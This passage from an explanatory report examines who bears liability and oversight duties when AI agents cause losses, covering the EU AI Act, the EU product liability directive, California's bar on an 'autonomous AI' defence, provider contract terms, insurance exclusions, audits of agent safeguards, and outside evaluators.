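The AI Act assigns duties to roles, such as provider, deployer and importer, but an agent may combine a model from one company with tools, instructions and smaller agents from several others. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed this problem. They argue that the difficulty is a poor fit between existing duties and everything an agent does from start to finish, not a lack of regulation.

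Their test for human oversight requires more than a person in the loop. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act, and a procedure for when something goes wrong. Agents make each of these harder to provide. An overseer may see only the final output when the mistake happened in an earlier request to another company's tool, and that company may hold the only log. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out at which points the duties to monitor, intervene and compensate should pass from one company to the next. Meanwhile, a shop can already ask its suppliers for access to their logs.

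### Compensation without proof of carelessness

Under the EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), someone harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products first supplied or put into use after 8 December 2026.

It allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. If a defective agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim. PocketOS could not have claimed for its database, because it is a company and the data was for business. The scarf buyer could not claim the missing £6 either, because that loss did not result from any of these kinds of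 damage.

Liability is harder to settle when an AI system gives false advice. A recital to the directive, reproduced by Lexaris, treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. If a chatbot's wrong answer about medicine injures someone, courts will have to decide whether the harm came from defective software, as the injured person may argue, or from information, as the manufacturer may argue.

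The directive does not require a check before release, but it determines how a failed check affects the manufacturer's liability. Suppose a defective agent in a home heating system turns off the heating in January and a pipe bursts. An installer should have noticed the bad setting but didn't. The manufacturer still owes the householder full compensation, although it may recover some of the money from the installer under national law. If the householder had carelessly approved the agent's change, a court could reduce the compensation, but approving a prompt that gave no hint of the danger would be weak evidence of carelessness.

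Manufacturers also have a reason to keep good records. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A court must make a similar presumption if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may remove that defence, as Finland does.

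A deployer may count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that builds its own agent could therefore be liable for injuries the agent causes. So could a company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then puts it into use. Changing a few instructions probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but giving a chatbot control of machinery might.

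Countries were slow to prepare. Less than four months before the deadline, law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had passed the necessary laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts.

#### The law that Europe withdrew

People whose losses fall outside the directive must rely on contracts or on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

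Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, discuss gaps in the rules, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along a chain of suppliers.

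Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act's oversight duties are mainly owed to regulators, and a fine for breaking them would not repay anyone who had lost money. Her opponents would need to show that people with good claims are losing under existing national law, but the reported debate contains no figures on this.

### Blaming the machine in California

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

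The law still lets a company argue that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. A company could therefore use Matthias's argument about a responsibility gap to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A court would have to decide whether the company needed to foresee the particular mistake or only that its AI would sometimes make mistakes.

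The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule applies to companies that deploy AI as well as those that build it. A small deployer may have no way to inspect the model whose behaviour it must answer for, so its contract with the supplier becomes more important. That contract may determine whether the deployer can recover any of what it pays out.

The rules differ in whether they require anyone to look at an output first:

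| Rule | Check before release? | Who answers for harm or a breach |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* (negligence) | No, but the company must take reasonable care over accuracy | The company that deployed the chatbot |
| US federal court filings | Yes, by the lawyer who signs | The lawyer, and sometimes the firm |
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | No, but someone must be able to oversee the system | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties |
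| AI Act, identification at a distance | Yes, by two people, with exceptions | Mainly the deployer |
| EU product liability | No | The manufacturer, even if it was careful |
| California's rule on autonomy | No | Whoever other law makes liable |

Liability gives a company a reason to check an AI agent's work even where no rule requires it. The incentive is weak when each loss is small. Few people would sue over £6, so the shop might never pay for most of its underpayments.

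### What agent providers put in their contracts

Providers' terms generally leave the checking to the customer. The 2025 versions of three providers' terms differ mainly in how much they specify:

- OpenAI's terms of use required users to evaluate output for accuracy and suitability before using or sharing it, with human review "as appropriate".
- Anthropic's commercial terms made business customers responsible for deciding whether output suited their purpose and where it needed human review. They also had to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.
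- GitHub's terms for Copilot left customers responsible for their code, including any suggestions from Copilot that they accepted.

None of these terms define an adequate review, so a customer could comply on paper with very little checking. A duty to evaluate output "before using or sharing" it also fits agents badly. The shop could meet that duty for its agent's emails only by holding them in a queue for review, or by arguing that human review was not appropriate for them.

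These contracts do not bind the shop's customers, who can still claim against the shop, but they affect how much the shop can then recover from the provider. Business terms commonly cap the provider's liability at the fees the business paid over the previous twelve months. If the shop pays £200 a month for its agent and loses £50,000 through the agent's errors, this cap would limit its claim to £2,400, even if it could prove the provider was at fault. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

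In the EU, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the product liability directive. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves to some extent. For example, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm if the software proves defective.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay for losses that a deployer can't recover from its provider, but some insurers have begun to exclude them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed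 exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. An insurer may not add a permitted exclusion to every policy, so a deployer would need to check its own policy.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. In the Financial Times' example, a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The policy would not pay for one costly mistake by a chatbot that was still 95% accurate, so Air Canada might have received nothing for Moffatt's claim.

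The insurer has to measure how well the tool performs before it can price such a policy. That gives the deployer a reason to test its agent and watch for deterioration, but not to check each answer before release. An insurer could also agree to pay for wrong refunds only if a person had approved every refund over £100. The shop could then also use its records to prove those approvals to the insurer.

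### Whether an affected person can challenge the result

Legal rights do little for someone who can't find out what an agent did. The scarf buyer never used the shop's coding agent and may not know it exists. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents and found far more about what agents do than about how anyone checks them. They propose following an action through seven stages. The table applies these stages to her refund and shows how many of the documents clearly or partly described the safeguard or function for each stage.

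| Stage | Question about the refund | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who let the agent change refund code, and how much of it? | 17 | 38 |
| Action | Which change altered the amount? | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | Can the shop connect her £10 to that change? | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | Could someone have stopped it before the money went out? | 6 | 40 |
| Validation | Did anyone compare it with the finance team's policy? | 4 | 36 |
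| Recovery | Can the shop find everyone affected and pay them? | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | Whom can she ask to review her refund? | 1 | 28 |

The stages have to connect. Even if the shop has a good complaints department, staff who can't trace her £10 to the code change may pay her £6 and leave the rule as it is. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving affected people an identifier for the agent's action, so they can challenge the action without access to the agent or its full log.

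The "partial" column matters because most of the documents mentioned a measure such as human review or rollback but did not explain when the review took place or what anyone could undo. Under the researchers' strict standard, a second run of the same model did not automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a general study of how to design AI that people can contest, not an account of a working agent.

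Companies may well have safeguards that the audited documents don't mention. Of the 63 documents, 46 were research papers, which are usually meant to explain what an agent can do. An airline's appeal procedure is more likely to be in its terms of service or staff manual, and a research agent that has never dealt with a customer doesn't need one. But the pattern was similar in the other 17 documents, which included technical documentation and governance frameworks. Eleven clearly described the agent's use of tools, one a checkpoint, and none a means of recovery. This group is small, and the researchers chose documents for their technical detail rather than to form a representative sample.

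More detailed logs can expose customers and employees to surveillance, so they would not necessarily solve the problem. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent. Someone must be able to trace its mistakes, but its log may contain intimate details about patients. Both groups of researchers favour giving each person only the part of the record they need. The scarf buyer would see how the shop calculated her refund, while an investigator could see which agent changed the code and who approved it.

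### What outside assessors examine

Outsiders examine the agents that companies sell, but mostly their design and testing. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about third-party testing. Like the audit by Shi and DiFranzo, the index records what companies disclose, so an agent with no published results may still have been tested extensively.

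Some developers have since given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

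These assessors can learn things no customer could, such as how a developer responds when its own tests go badly. But they examine models and the companies that make them, not the work that customers' agents release, so an assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI would never see the shop's discount policy or the scarf buyer's refund.
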